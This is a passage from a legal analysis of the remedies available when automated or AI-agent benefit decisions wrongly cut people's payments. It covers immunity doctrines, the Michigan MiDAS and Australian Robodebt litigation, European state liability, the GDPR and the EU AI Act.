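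*Berkovitz* leaves a claimant one way around the discretionary function exception. If a regulation required an official to review the file before anyone stopped a benefit, and no official did, the exception does not apply because the agency had no discretion to protect. Unfortunately, this exposes an agency that writes firm safeguards to claims that an agency with vague guidance avoids. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues governments, argues in *Federal Tort Claims Act* that courts have stretched the exception well beyond what Congress intended. *Gaubert* gives that complaint some support, because almost any management decision can be described afterwards as a trade-off.

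Wrong advice falls under a separate exception. The government keeps its immunity for claims arising out of misrepresentation, deceit, libel, false arrest and several other wrongs that the LSU Law Center lists. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the buyers of a house had relied on a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that the exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. It therefore bars any claim based on the agent's answer about the pay rise. But in *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Court let a homeowner sue over careless federal supervision of building work, because her loss came from the supervision and not from anything officials had told her. The duplicate payment of the parent's fine looks more like *Block*, since the agent acted on her account and she didn't rely on anything it said. When an agent both gives advice and takes actions, lawyers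 will be able to describe many cases as either misrepresentation or careless conduct.

A constitutional claim would not help her. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), officials had wrongly ended people's disability benefits and later restored them with arrears. The claimants wanted damages for the months they had gone without money for food, housing or medical care. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had designed a system for correcting benefit errors and left such damages out. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court all but ended damages claims that rest directly on the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

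Getting a decision reversed is much easier than winning damages. In the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, the government has waived immunity for suits seeking "relief other than money damages". A judge can set aside an unlawful or arbitrary decision and send it back to the agency. The Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988) that an order to pay what a statute already requires is not an award of damages. Some programmes, including Social Security, have their own route to court with a similar effect. So a federal claimant in the parent's position could expect to recover her 2,000 of arrears and have the debt struck out, but not to recover the overdraft interest.

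### State governments and orders about the future

American states run most benefit programmes for people on low incomes, and they have their own sovereign immunity. The text of the Eleventh Amendment bars federal courts only from hearing suits against a state by citizens of another state or a foreign country, but the Supreme Court has long read it as also barring suits by the state's own citizens.

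The main way around sovereign immunity is *Ex parte Young* (1908), which allows a federal court to order a state official to stop breaking federal law. In theory, an official who breaks federal law is not acting as the state, so the order does not bind the state. This is a useful fiction, but it allows only orders about future conduct. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois officials had processed applications for aid to elderly, blind and disabled people more slowly than federal rules allowed. The Supreme Court upheld the order for future compliance but struck out the order to pay the benefits people had missed, because that money would have come from the state treasury.

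An Arkansas case tested what people can gain from a court order that governs only a state's future conduct. The state's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to set the hours by professional judgement. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm, and almost half of the beneficiaries lost hours. Seven of them sued in state court, alleging that their care had fallen by an average of 43 per cent. They asked the court to declare the rule behind the change invalid and did not seek money. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

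In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm because it had given the public too little notice before starting. The department appealed, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported. It also adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned him by five to two because the emergency rule had put the department in compliance with his order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. A claimant who wins on procedure may therefore still have her hours cut by the same software under a properly announced rule.

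The department brought in a new assessment tool in January 2019. Three more people then sued in federal court, and the Eighth Circuit decided their case, *Elder v. Gillespie*, in 2022. Two of them had lost some of their hours of care, and the third, Ginger Elder, had lost all of hers. They had asked the department to continue their care until their appeals were decided, as Medicaid rules require, but it cut their care anyway for two to three months. The department conceded the mistake and restored the care after they sued or their lawyer contacted it, then argued that nothing was left for a court to order. The judges disagreed because the department reassessed people every year with the same tool and had no plans to change it, so the same harm could happen again.

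Three years later the same court, the Eighth Circuit, went the other way in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025), in an opinion by the same judge, Lavenski Smith. Nebraska had ended Gillian Filyaw's Medicaid with a notice that gave the reason as "income exceeds standards". She alleged that 22,000 other people had received the same notice. She had not used her right to appeal within the state system. The court held that any defect in the notice was a single past act and that her continued lack of insurance was a lingering effect, not a continuing violation, so immunity protected the state. In her petition in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025), Filyaw asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a suit like hers alleges an ongoing violation. The Court declined to hear the case on 20 January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*.

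The difference matters for automated benefits because in the Eighth Circuit, a person who misses the appeal deadline may lose even the chance to have a federal court reinstate their benefits. People who get a vague notice, or never see the notice, are the most likely to miss the deadline.

### Suing officials personally

Edelman bars back payments from the state treasury, so some claimants sue the officials themselves. Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets a person sue anyone who violates her federal rights while using state power. Immunity still applies when an official is sued in his "official capacity", because that is really a suit against the state. Claimants can instead seek money from the official personally by suing him in his individual capacity.

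An official is not liable under section 1983 for what her subordinates did unless the claimant shows that she was personally involved, for instance by creating or applying the unlawful policy. Qualified immunity also protects her unless she violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. In *Elder*, the directors and lawyers of the Arkansas department claimed this immunity, and the court refused it at an early stage of the case. It held that beneficiaries have a clearly established right to adequate notice when a state cuts their benefits, and noted a 2016 ruling against the same programme on the same point.

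Claims involving an AI agent will often be harder to win. Officials can argue that no earlier ruling dealt with this kind of failure, and each can say that someone else configured the agent. Rulings like *Elder* help mainly where the agent breaks an old, simple rule, such as the duty to tell people why their payments have stopped.

Claims under benefits statutes, as distinct from the Constitution, are also getting harder to bring. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* that individuals can rarely use section 1983 to enforce conditions that Congress attaches to federal money. After Oklahoma denied Max and Peggy Lancaster's Medicaid applications, the couple sued. The Tenth Circuit held in December 2025 that the provision they relied on gave them no right to sue, which leaves such applicants with the state's own appeals, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Medicaid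 Act Does Not Provide Private Right of Action*.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Claimants in Michigan got damages from the state, but it took more than eight years. Government Technology reported that the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided unemployment fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. The agency averaged the wages an employer had reported for a quarter over all its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings. The system sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, it found fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people faced criminal charges.

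MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. The state reviewed some of them and found 93 per cent wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then turned to about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. Partway through, it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, was a reason for 72 per cent of those reversals. The two batches may have differed in other ways, but an official's involvement plainly did not make the findings reliable, since a bad rule can lead staff as well as software to wrong results.

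Grant Bauserman drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had concealed information and owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline. In June 2015, while his protest was unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

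The agency argued that Bauserman had sued too late, because a claim against the state of Michigan requires notice within six months. The Court of Appeals agreed in 2017, counting from the agency's decision. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months start on the day a person first loses property. It reversed the decision for Bauserman and another claimant, Teddy Broe, but a third claimant, Karl Williams, was still too late.

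In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a person can claim damages from the state for a breach of the Michigan Constitution. Justice Cavanagh wrote for the majority that courts can award these damages without the legislature's permission, unless the constitution gives enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided a remedy at least as protective as a court's. Neither exception applied. The unemployment statute let people appeal against a benefit decision, but these plaintiffs were complaining that the agency had used MiDAS to take their property before giving them a chance to be heard.

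The majority also held the state responsible for the acts of its staff, whether or not they were following a policy. That makes a claim like Bauserman's much easier to apply to an AI agent than one under the federal Act. Bauserman's claim was against the agency itself for using the system, so no one had to identify a careless employee.

Justice Viviano, who dissented with Justice Zahra, thought the court had taken over the legislature's job. In his view, judges may order officials to stop violating the constitution, but only the legislature can create a claim for money. He also objected that a legislative remedy would now count as adequate only if it matched what the court would have chosen. Justice Clement dissented because the majority had replaced the existing test when the plaintiffs had not asked it to. Justice Welch, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that an adequate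 remedy need not make a person whole. She left the legislature room to limit the state's liability by providing better procedures. Courts in other states are about evenly divided on whether to allow claims for money over constitutional violations.

The 2022 ruling let the case go ahead, but no court decided whether the agency was liable. The parties settled for $20 million. The state had lost on immunity, but a spokesperson for the attorney general said the settlement still depended on the legislature approving the money, which it did within months of the ruling, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

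The agency said about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Of the 9,989 people who came forward, just over 3,000 qualified (WXYZ, *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*). Their lawyer said each would get more than 100 per cent of their loss, with extra for people who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*). The court gave final approval in January 2024, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General promised payments by the end of March (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).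 The other 37,000 or so received nothing from the settlement, though many had stood accused of fraud for months or years. Other claimants sued the software companies separately, in *Cahoo v. SAS*.

A second class action accused the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency of collecting alleged overpayments before it had decided people's protests. The case ended in a $55 million settlement fund, according to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Legal Reader reported that about $34 million was left for 23,212 people after fees and costs, or roughly $1,500 each.

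### India's two answers

India's Constitution allows suits against the government in roughly the cases where its colonial predecessors could be sued, so judges had to work out what those cases were. *Kasturi Lal v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1965) concerned a gold merchant whom police in Meerut had arrested in 1947, seizing his gold and silver. A head constable stole the gold from the police store and fled to Pakistan. The Supreme Court accepted that the police had been careless but held the state immune, because only a sovereign has the powers of arrest and seizure. The judges were unhappy with the result and urged legislation, which Parliament never passed.

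The Court later found another way to award money. In *Nilabati Behera v. State of Orissa* (1993), a mother wrote to the Court about her 22-year-old son, who was found dead beside a railway line the day after police took him into custody. The Court treated her letter as a petition and ordered the state to pay her 150,000 rupees. It held that the Constitution itself provides compensation for breach of a fundamental right, and that sovereign immunity is no defence to such a claim. The Michigan majority reasoned similarly three decades later. Indian judges have since said that *Kasturi Lal* has lost much of its force, and in 1994 the Court made a state pay for fertiliser that its officers had seized and let spoil.

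Indian courts have mostly awarded constitutional compensation for deaths, injuries and unlawful detention. A family that went hungry because an agent stopped its rations might qualify, since the Court reads the right to life as including livelihood. A parent who missed five payments and later received them would find it harder to qualify. But paying child benefit is hardly a power that only a sovereign has, so she could bring an ordinary negligence suit with less risk that *Kasturi Lal* would bar it.

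### Duties that nobody can invoke

A government can also avoid liability through the wording of its AI rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's framework for responsible use requires an agency to "provide notice to those who may be impacted" by its AI, but a clause in the same framework says it creates no right enforceable against the state. An official who fails to give notice has therefore broken an internal instruction, but the people affected cannot sue the state under the framework.

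The state had made less progress on letting people challenge and correct its AI-assisted decisions. Its July 2026 roadmap recommends creating a feedback mechanism by December 2026, adding AI liaison staff by December 2027, and keeping a person in charge of final benefit decisions, but these recommendations are not binding. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one council member told the researchers. They found no instrument in force that gives people a specific right to challenge or correct these decisions.

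Gaikwad and colleagues note that North Carolina's benefit claimants keep their ordinary rights to contest a decision, including a county hearing, a state hearing and judicial review. But claimants who are not told that software was involved have little reason to suspect it. The study is based on documents and interviews and does not measure how many people have lost out. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

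### The parent in an American state

If the parent lives in a US state and the sums are the same in dollars, her best option is to appeal within the benefit system before the deadline. A hearing officer can restore the benefit, order payment of the $2,000 in arrears and cancel the $2,400 debt. Immunity does not arise because state law provides for the payments. In some programmes, a prompt appeal also keeps the benefit in place until the hearing.

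If the notice went to an online account that she never opened and the deadline passed, she has little recourse. *Edelman* would bar a federal court from ordering the state to pay the arrears. In Nebraska or Arkansas, *Filyaw* would probably bar it from ordering reinstatement as well, unless she could show, like Elder, that the same agent would soon assess her again by the same method. She might argue that each deduction towards the false debt is a new violation, but in 2025 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument from a woman who could have appealed and had not.

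For the overdraft interest and the flat, she could sue the officials who approved the agent, but they would plead qualified immunity. Many states have tort claims acts modelled on the federal one, often with a ceiling on damages, and she would have the same difficulty finding an employee under those. In Michigan she could sue the state directly for a breach of its constitution. The agency would reply that the hearing was an adequate remedy, and it could quote Justice Welch. She could answer that the court let Bauserman claim even though the agency had returned his money too.

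Under the 2019 ruling, her six-month deadline would run from the first payment she missed. If she waited the five months it took the agency to correct her benefit, she would have about a month left.

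## What must be shown where the state can be sued

A person whose claim is not barred by immunity must still prove what that country's law requires before the state has to pay damages. Some claims require proof that the decision was unlawful, others that an official was careless, and a few that an official knew the decision was unlawful. An AI agent can make an unlawful decision without anyone being careless or knowing about it, so the outcome will often depend on which test applies.

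### England

Parliament ended most of the Crown's (in law, central government's) immunity with the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Section 2 makes the Crown liable for torts committed by its servants or agents as if it were a private person. But the Crown is liable for an employee's act only if the victim could have sued the employee personally. Someone harmed by software therefore still has to find a person who did something wrong, much as she would under the American federal Act.

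An unlawful decision is not in itself a tort. On judicial review, the procedure for testing whether a public body acted lawfully, a court can cancel the decision, but the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets it award damages only if the claimant could have won them in an ordinary action. In *Johnson* (2020), the software for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, counted two months' wages in one month whenever a payday fell just before a weekend or holiday, so some working mothers' payments swung widely. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally in not fixing this, even though fixing it meant changing the computer system. Such a finding gives no right to damages, but the department then changed its regulations.

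The usual justification is that officials apply complicated rules to millions of people and will sometimes get the law wrong without deserving blame. In 2008 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggested a compromise in which public bodies would pay compensation for "serious fault" in their distinctly public work. The government opposed the idea, and the Commission dropped it in 2010.

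That leaves negligence, which requires the public body to have owed the claimant a duty of care. The Supreme Court has held, in cases such as *Robinson* (2018), that public bodies owe the same duties as private people. They must avoid causing harm, but they seldom have to pay for failing to provide a benefit, even one that a statute requires. Benefit claimants have done badly in negligence. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), an officer wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit. The man won his appeal and then sued for negligence, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Parliament had already given him a right of appeal. It reached a similar result in *Rowley* (2007), a case about mistakes in collecting child maintenance.

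*Neil Martin* (2007) went partly the other way. A builder had applied for a tax certificate, and a tax office employee filled in an application for a different document in his name without his authority. The court held that the tax office owed the builder no general duty to process his application carefully, but that it could be liable for the employee who had taken it upon himself to apply for him. By that reasoning, the people behind an agent that files forms for citizens may owe them a greater duty of care than the people behind an agent that only decides claims.

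Misfeasance in public office is the tort for deliberate abuse of power. In *Three Rivers* (2000), brought by depositors who had lost money when the bank BCCI collapsed, the House of Lords held that an official commits it by acting in order to injure someone, or by acting unlawfully while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the act is unlawful and will probably cause harm. The depositors abandoned their claim in 2005, partway through the trial. Because the law does not treat software as having knowledge, a claim over an AI agent would have to concern an official who kept it running after learning that its decisions were unlawful.

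A claimant under the Human Rights Act 1998 does not have to show a duty of care or guilty knowledge. A court can award damages against a public authority that breaches a Convention right, but only if money is necessary to give the victim "just satisfaction". Courts keep the sums low. In *Anufrijeva* (2003), a case about delays and errors in supporting asylum seekers, the Court of Appeal held that maladministration breaches the right to family life only when its consequences are serious. Five months without child benefit might be serious enough if the family lost its home, but probably not otherwise.

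### Robodebt: a debt of $1.48

Australia's law on these points is close to England's, and Robodebt tested it on a large scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government took people's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system asked the person to explain the difference and raised a debt if they did not.

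Like Michigan's wage averaging, the method works only for people with steady pay. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, averages $500 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having hidden $500 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) shows the arithmetic behind Deanna Amato's debt. Amato worked in hospitality, began full-time study in 2012 and drew a student benefit from April to June that year. Her employer had reported pay of $24,811 for the tax year. The department divided this by 366 days to get $67.79 a day, multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight, and used that figure in place of the income she had reported for each fortnight. It concluded that it had overpaid her by $2,924.28, but the two payments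 she had received for those months totalled only $2,882.20. The debt was larger because the department had counted a fortnight for which it never paid her. It also added a penalty of $291.10.

The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87, and she found out four months later from her accountant. She sued in June 2019. In July the department used its statutory powers to request records from her employer and bank, and received them within two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others.

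The debts were unlawful because social security law tied the benefit to a person's earnings in each fortnight. An annual average does not prove fortnightly earnings unless evidence shows the person's pay was steady. The government raised debts without proof and left people to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 it conceded Amato's case. The court's order recorded that the department "could not have been satisfied" that she owed the alleged amount, and the government accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. A tribunal had rejected averaging about 29 times by May 2017, and the government had carried on without testing the point in court.

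The government raised at least $1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021).

### Why restitution was the stronger claim

The class action, filed in November 2019, relied on unjust enrichment and negligence. Under unjust enrichment, a court can order restitution, which means a party must return a benefit it gained at someone else's expense without a good legal reason. The claimants had to show that the government received money, that the money came from them, and that keeping it would be unjust. The government conceded the first two for nearly all claimants.

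On the third, the leading authority was the English case *Woolwich* (1992). A building society had paid tax under invalid regulations, and the House of Lords held that money a public authority collects under an unlawful demand is recoverable as of right. Murphy thought an Australian court would probably follow it. The claim does not depend on whether anyone was careless, or on whether a person or a program made the mistake. The government argued that it could keep any money people might owe it on other grounds. Murphy thought this defence was weak, since the government had gathered almost no evidence of other debts and could claim any real ones in the proper way.

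He thought the negligence claim was weak. Australian courts had repeatedly held that social security officials owe claimants no duty of care in deciding their benefits, mainly because the legislation provides its own system of review. He did not accept the government's warning of unlimited liability, because the government knew who was affected. Even if the claim had succeeded, it would have added little, because the claimants were mostly seeking the same money. They also wanted compensation for stress and stigma, but the law was unsettled on whether they could recover it without a recognised psychiatric illness.

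By then the government was already refunding the money. It had promised in mid-2020 to return everything it had collected, and by December it had repaid $707.9 million. The remaining dispute was mostly about interest. At the court's usual rate of about 5.5 per cent, interest on $721 million for one to three years comes to between $40 million and $119 million. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, for $112 million including legal costs, and the government admitted no liability. No court ruled on either claim, though Murphy thought the settlement very favourable.

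The settlement paid less than $300 a person on average. People who had faced a false debt but paid nothing towards it received no money, because the government had gained nothing from them. About 202,000 others also received nothing, mostly because their debts were based on real payslips and bank statements. All of them gave up the right to sue on the claims in the case. Restitution is a strong remedy for money taken, but it does not compensate people for months of fear.

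### What the royal commission added

The claimants had also alleged that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence of that and thought a massive blunder was more likely.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Beach (2026) quoted the inquiry at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the second settlement. In late 2014 the social services department's lawyers had advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would or might need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and the legal doubts, and stated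 that no legislation was required.

This evidence made a misfeasance claim possible. Two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 for leave to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that the class could bring one over the conduct of five senior officials in the two departments. Beach thought the government could easily have been held liable for any misfeasance by them, since they were running its own debt programme with ministers' approval. Proving what each official knew would have been harder. He considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme continued for nearly three years despite its well-known problems. No trial took place, so no court has found any of the five liable.

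After mediation in July 2025, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland described this as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The government also agreed to pay up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the scheme. Beach approved the terms on 23 June 2026 and set aside the 2021 settlement, though people keep what they received under it.

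The new terms cover harm that restitution could not. If the government took more from someone than she owed, she can receive $1,750 without proving any loss. Someone who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can receive $1,000 if she shows that the false debt harmed her. Either can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness, up to $20,000 for certain other suffering, and uncapped aggravated damages. Close relatives can also claim if they became ill after a death to which a false debt materially contributed.

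The claims process is still under way. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028. The company that funded the appeal has gone to a higher court over the $35 million Beach allowed it out of the compensation, according to Caulfield (2026), *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. People had to register to be paid, which the 2021 settlement had not required, and about 125,000 did, SBS reported. Any compensation left at the end goes back to the government.

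Robodebt's victims eventually had documents showing that lawyers had warned officials about the rule before the scheme started. With an AI agent there may be no such warning, because the error may be in how a model processes certain records and may become apparent only after thousands of decisions. Restitution would still return any money taken. A misfeasance claim would probably have to start from when complaints and appeals the agency lost made the pattern hard to miss, and an agency that never collected them could more easily claim it didn't know about the problem.

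### Germany, France and the Netherlands

In Germany, Section 839 of the Civil Code makes an official liable for deliberately or carelessly breaching a duty owed to the victim, and Article 34 of the Basic Law, the constitution, transfers that liability to the state. The victim does not have to name the official. Courts ask what a conscientious official in that post would have done, and they accept poor organisation of an office as a fault. If the official was only careless, the victim can claim from the state only if she cannot recover the loss from anyone else. She also loses the claim if she was at fault for not using a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss.

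In 1970, the Federal Court of Justice heard a case in which traffic lights had shown green in two conflicting directions and caused a collision, without anyone having been careless. The court refused compensation. In 1986, in a similar case, it allowed a claim under a North Rhine-Westphalia statute that covers unlawful measures by certain authorities regardless of fault. The federal parliament had passed a State Liability Act in 1981. Under that Act, if an authority let a technical device exercise public power in place of a person, a failure of the device counted as a breach of duty whenever the same failure by a person would have been one. That rule fits an AI agent well. The Constitutional Court struck the Act down in 1982 because the federation lacked the power to pass it. A constitutional amendment supplied the power in 1994, but parliament has not used it.

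French law is simpler for the claimant. Since the Council of State's *Driancourt* ruling of 1973, any unlawful decision counts as a fault, even if the official made an understandable mistake. The claimant must still prove a direct and certain loss, and usually fails if the authority could lawfully have made the same decision. A 2018 Constitutional Council ruling makes unlawfulness easier to show when an AI agent is involved. An authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the authority's control. It must also be able to explain in detail how the program reached the result, so an agency that cannot explain its agent's decision may have acted unlawfully for that reason alone.

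In France, the state can also be liable without fault, in two main forms. One covers dangerous objects and activities, a category that a benefits agent hardly fits. The other compensates people who bear an abnormal and special burden for the public good. "Special" means that few people suffer it, so the claim weakens as the agent harms more people in the same way.

The Dutch rule on missed deadlines is the harshest of the three. A person normally has six weeks to object to a decision. If she misses the deadline, the decision gains "formal legal force", and a court hearing a later damages claim must treat it as lawful, even if a timely challenge would certainly have succeeded. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Heesch v Van de Akker* (1986). There are narrow exceptions, for instance where the authority itself caused the missed deadline or has admitted that the decision was unlawful.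 If she challenges the decision in time and wins, the courts treat the authority as at fault without further proof.

The rule protects legal certainty and stops people from reopening old decisions by suing for money. That aim is fair for a building permit, on which neighbours and banks rely, but much less convincing for a benefit that an agent stopped in error, since nobody else relies on the mistake. The rule also penalises people who did not understand the letter, and it was one of the obstacles in the childcare benefits affair. French law has a narrower version, under which a person who misses the deadline for challenging a purely financial decision generally cannot claim the same sum as damages.

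### Two claims from EU law

EU law adds a claim against any member state that breaches it. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* and *Factortame* (1996), the Court of Justice held that the rule must be meant to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. A breach is sufficiently serious if the state manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. Courts consider how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable. Where the state had little or no discretion, the breach alone may be enough. National law may not add a separate requirement of fault. The claim does not cover errors that breach only national law, as many benefit errors do.

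Article 82 of the GDPR will probably be more useful. Anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. A ministry that runs a benefits agent will usually be a controller. The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a claimant must prove damage as well as a breach, but the damage need not be serious, and distress can count. The case concerned an algorithm that the Austrian postal service had used to estimate people's political leanings.

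Several later rulings favour claimants against public bodies. After hackers stole data on millions of people from the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that fear of misuse can count as damage and that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate. In another case, it held that the controller is presumed to be at fault and has to show that it was not responsible. Awards can be small. In January 2025, under a parallel law for EU institutions, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man 400 euros for unlawfully sending his IP address to the United States.

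A claimant still has to connect her loss to a breach of data protection law. Entering a false income in her file arguably breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate, and stopping a benefit by machine without a law that permits it breaches Article 22. A mistake about the benefit rules, made on accurate data, is harder to treat as a breach of data protection law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An authority that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, give trained people the power to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is involved in decisions about them. Before first using the system, the authority must register it and assess the risks to fundamental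 rights. People affected can complain to a supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

The Act gives victims no right to damages. It relies on supervision and fines, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make AI damages claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A breach of the Act can still help a claimant indirectly. A German court could treat the lack of a human overseer as a breach of official duty, and a French court could treat it as an illegality and therefore a fault.

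The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For benefit systems they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that duties the amendments do not mention keep their old dates, including the general transparency duties from August 2026. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its effect before December 2027 is doubtful. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

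The amendments also make the rights assessment lighter by letting an authority reuse parts of its data protection assessment. They allow authorities to process sensitive data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but do not require them to check for bias.

### The parent in Germany

Suppose the parent lives in Germany and the five months without benefit cost her 60 euros in overdraft interest and 3,000 euros for a forced move. She has one month to object to the stoppage. If she does, the office should restore the 2,000 euros and cancel the 2,400-euro debt, whether or not anyone was at fault. If she carelessly misses the deadline, she may also lose damages for any losses that an objection would have prevented.

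To recover the 3,060 euros, she could claim that officials breached their duty to establish the facts. The agent misread the record, and she would argue that a conscientious official would not have let it stop payments without testing it on irregular incomes or having someone check the result. The ministry would reply that the tests went well and that nobody could have foreseen this error. Her argument is stronger if the ministry had already received similar complaints, or if no law allowed the agent to decide alone. She would have to sue in a regional court, where she would need a lawyer even for this small a sum.

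Under Article 82, she would not have to prove fault. She would claim that the ministry processed a false income figure and, if no official was involved, made an automated decision that no law allowed. The ministry would have to prove that it was not responsible. She would still have to show that the stoppage caused the move, which the ministry would dispute if she was already behind with the rent. If she could prove only distress, she could expect little compensation. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate for people who had only lost control of their data in a leak at Facebook.

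German officials must also give correct information, so she could claim compensation for a fine she incurred by following the agent's answer about her pay rise. As in England and the United States, she could not claim the extra 40 euros a month.

The ministry could also answer the claim for careless official conduct by arguing that she should first pursue the contractor that built the agent. This defence would probably fail, because she has no contract with the firm and German tort law seldom makes a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

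## Contractors and model providers

A contractor whose agent harms people can be liable both to those people and to the state. The people harmed can claim directly from the contractor only under a rule that protects those who are not party to the government's contract. The state can claim under the contract, on whatever terms it agreed with the contractor, but does not have to share the proceeds with the people harmed.

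### Acting on the government's orders

American contractors have long argued that they should share the government's protection when they do its work. Their main authority is *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The federal government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the river then washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company owed the family nothing, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had followed its instructions. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its instructions, or if the government had no power to give them.

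GEO Group, which runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado, argued that this rule made it immune from suit. Detainees had to clean the common areas unpaid, and those who refused risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Other work paid $1 a day. When detainees sued, the trial judge found that the government's contract had not instructed GEO to adopt these policies, and GEO appealed before trial. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled without dissent on 25 February 2026 that *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a defence on the merits, so GEO could not appeal on the point until after the trial. A company that supplies a benefits system could therefore face years of litigation before a higher court considers the defence, which is a strong reason to settle.

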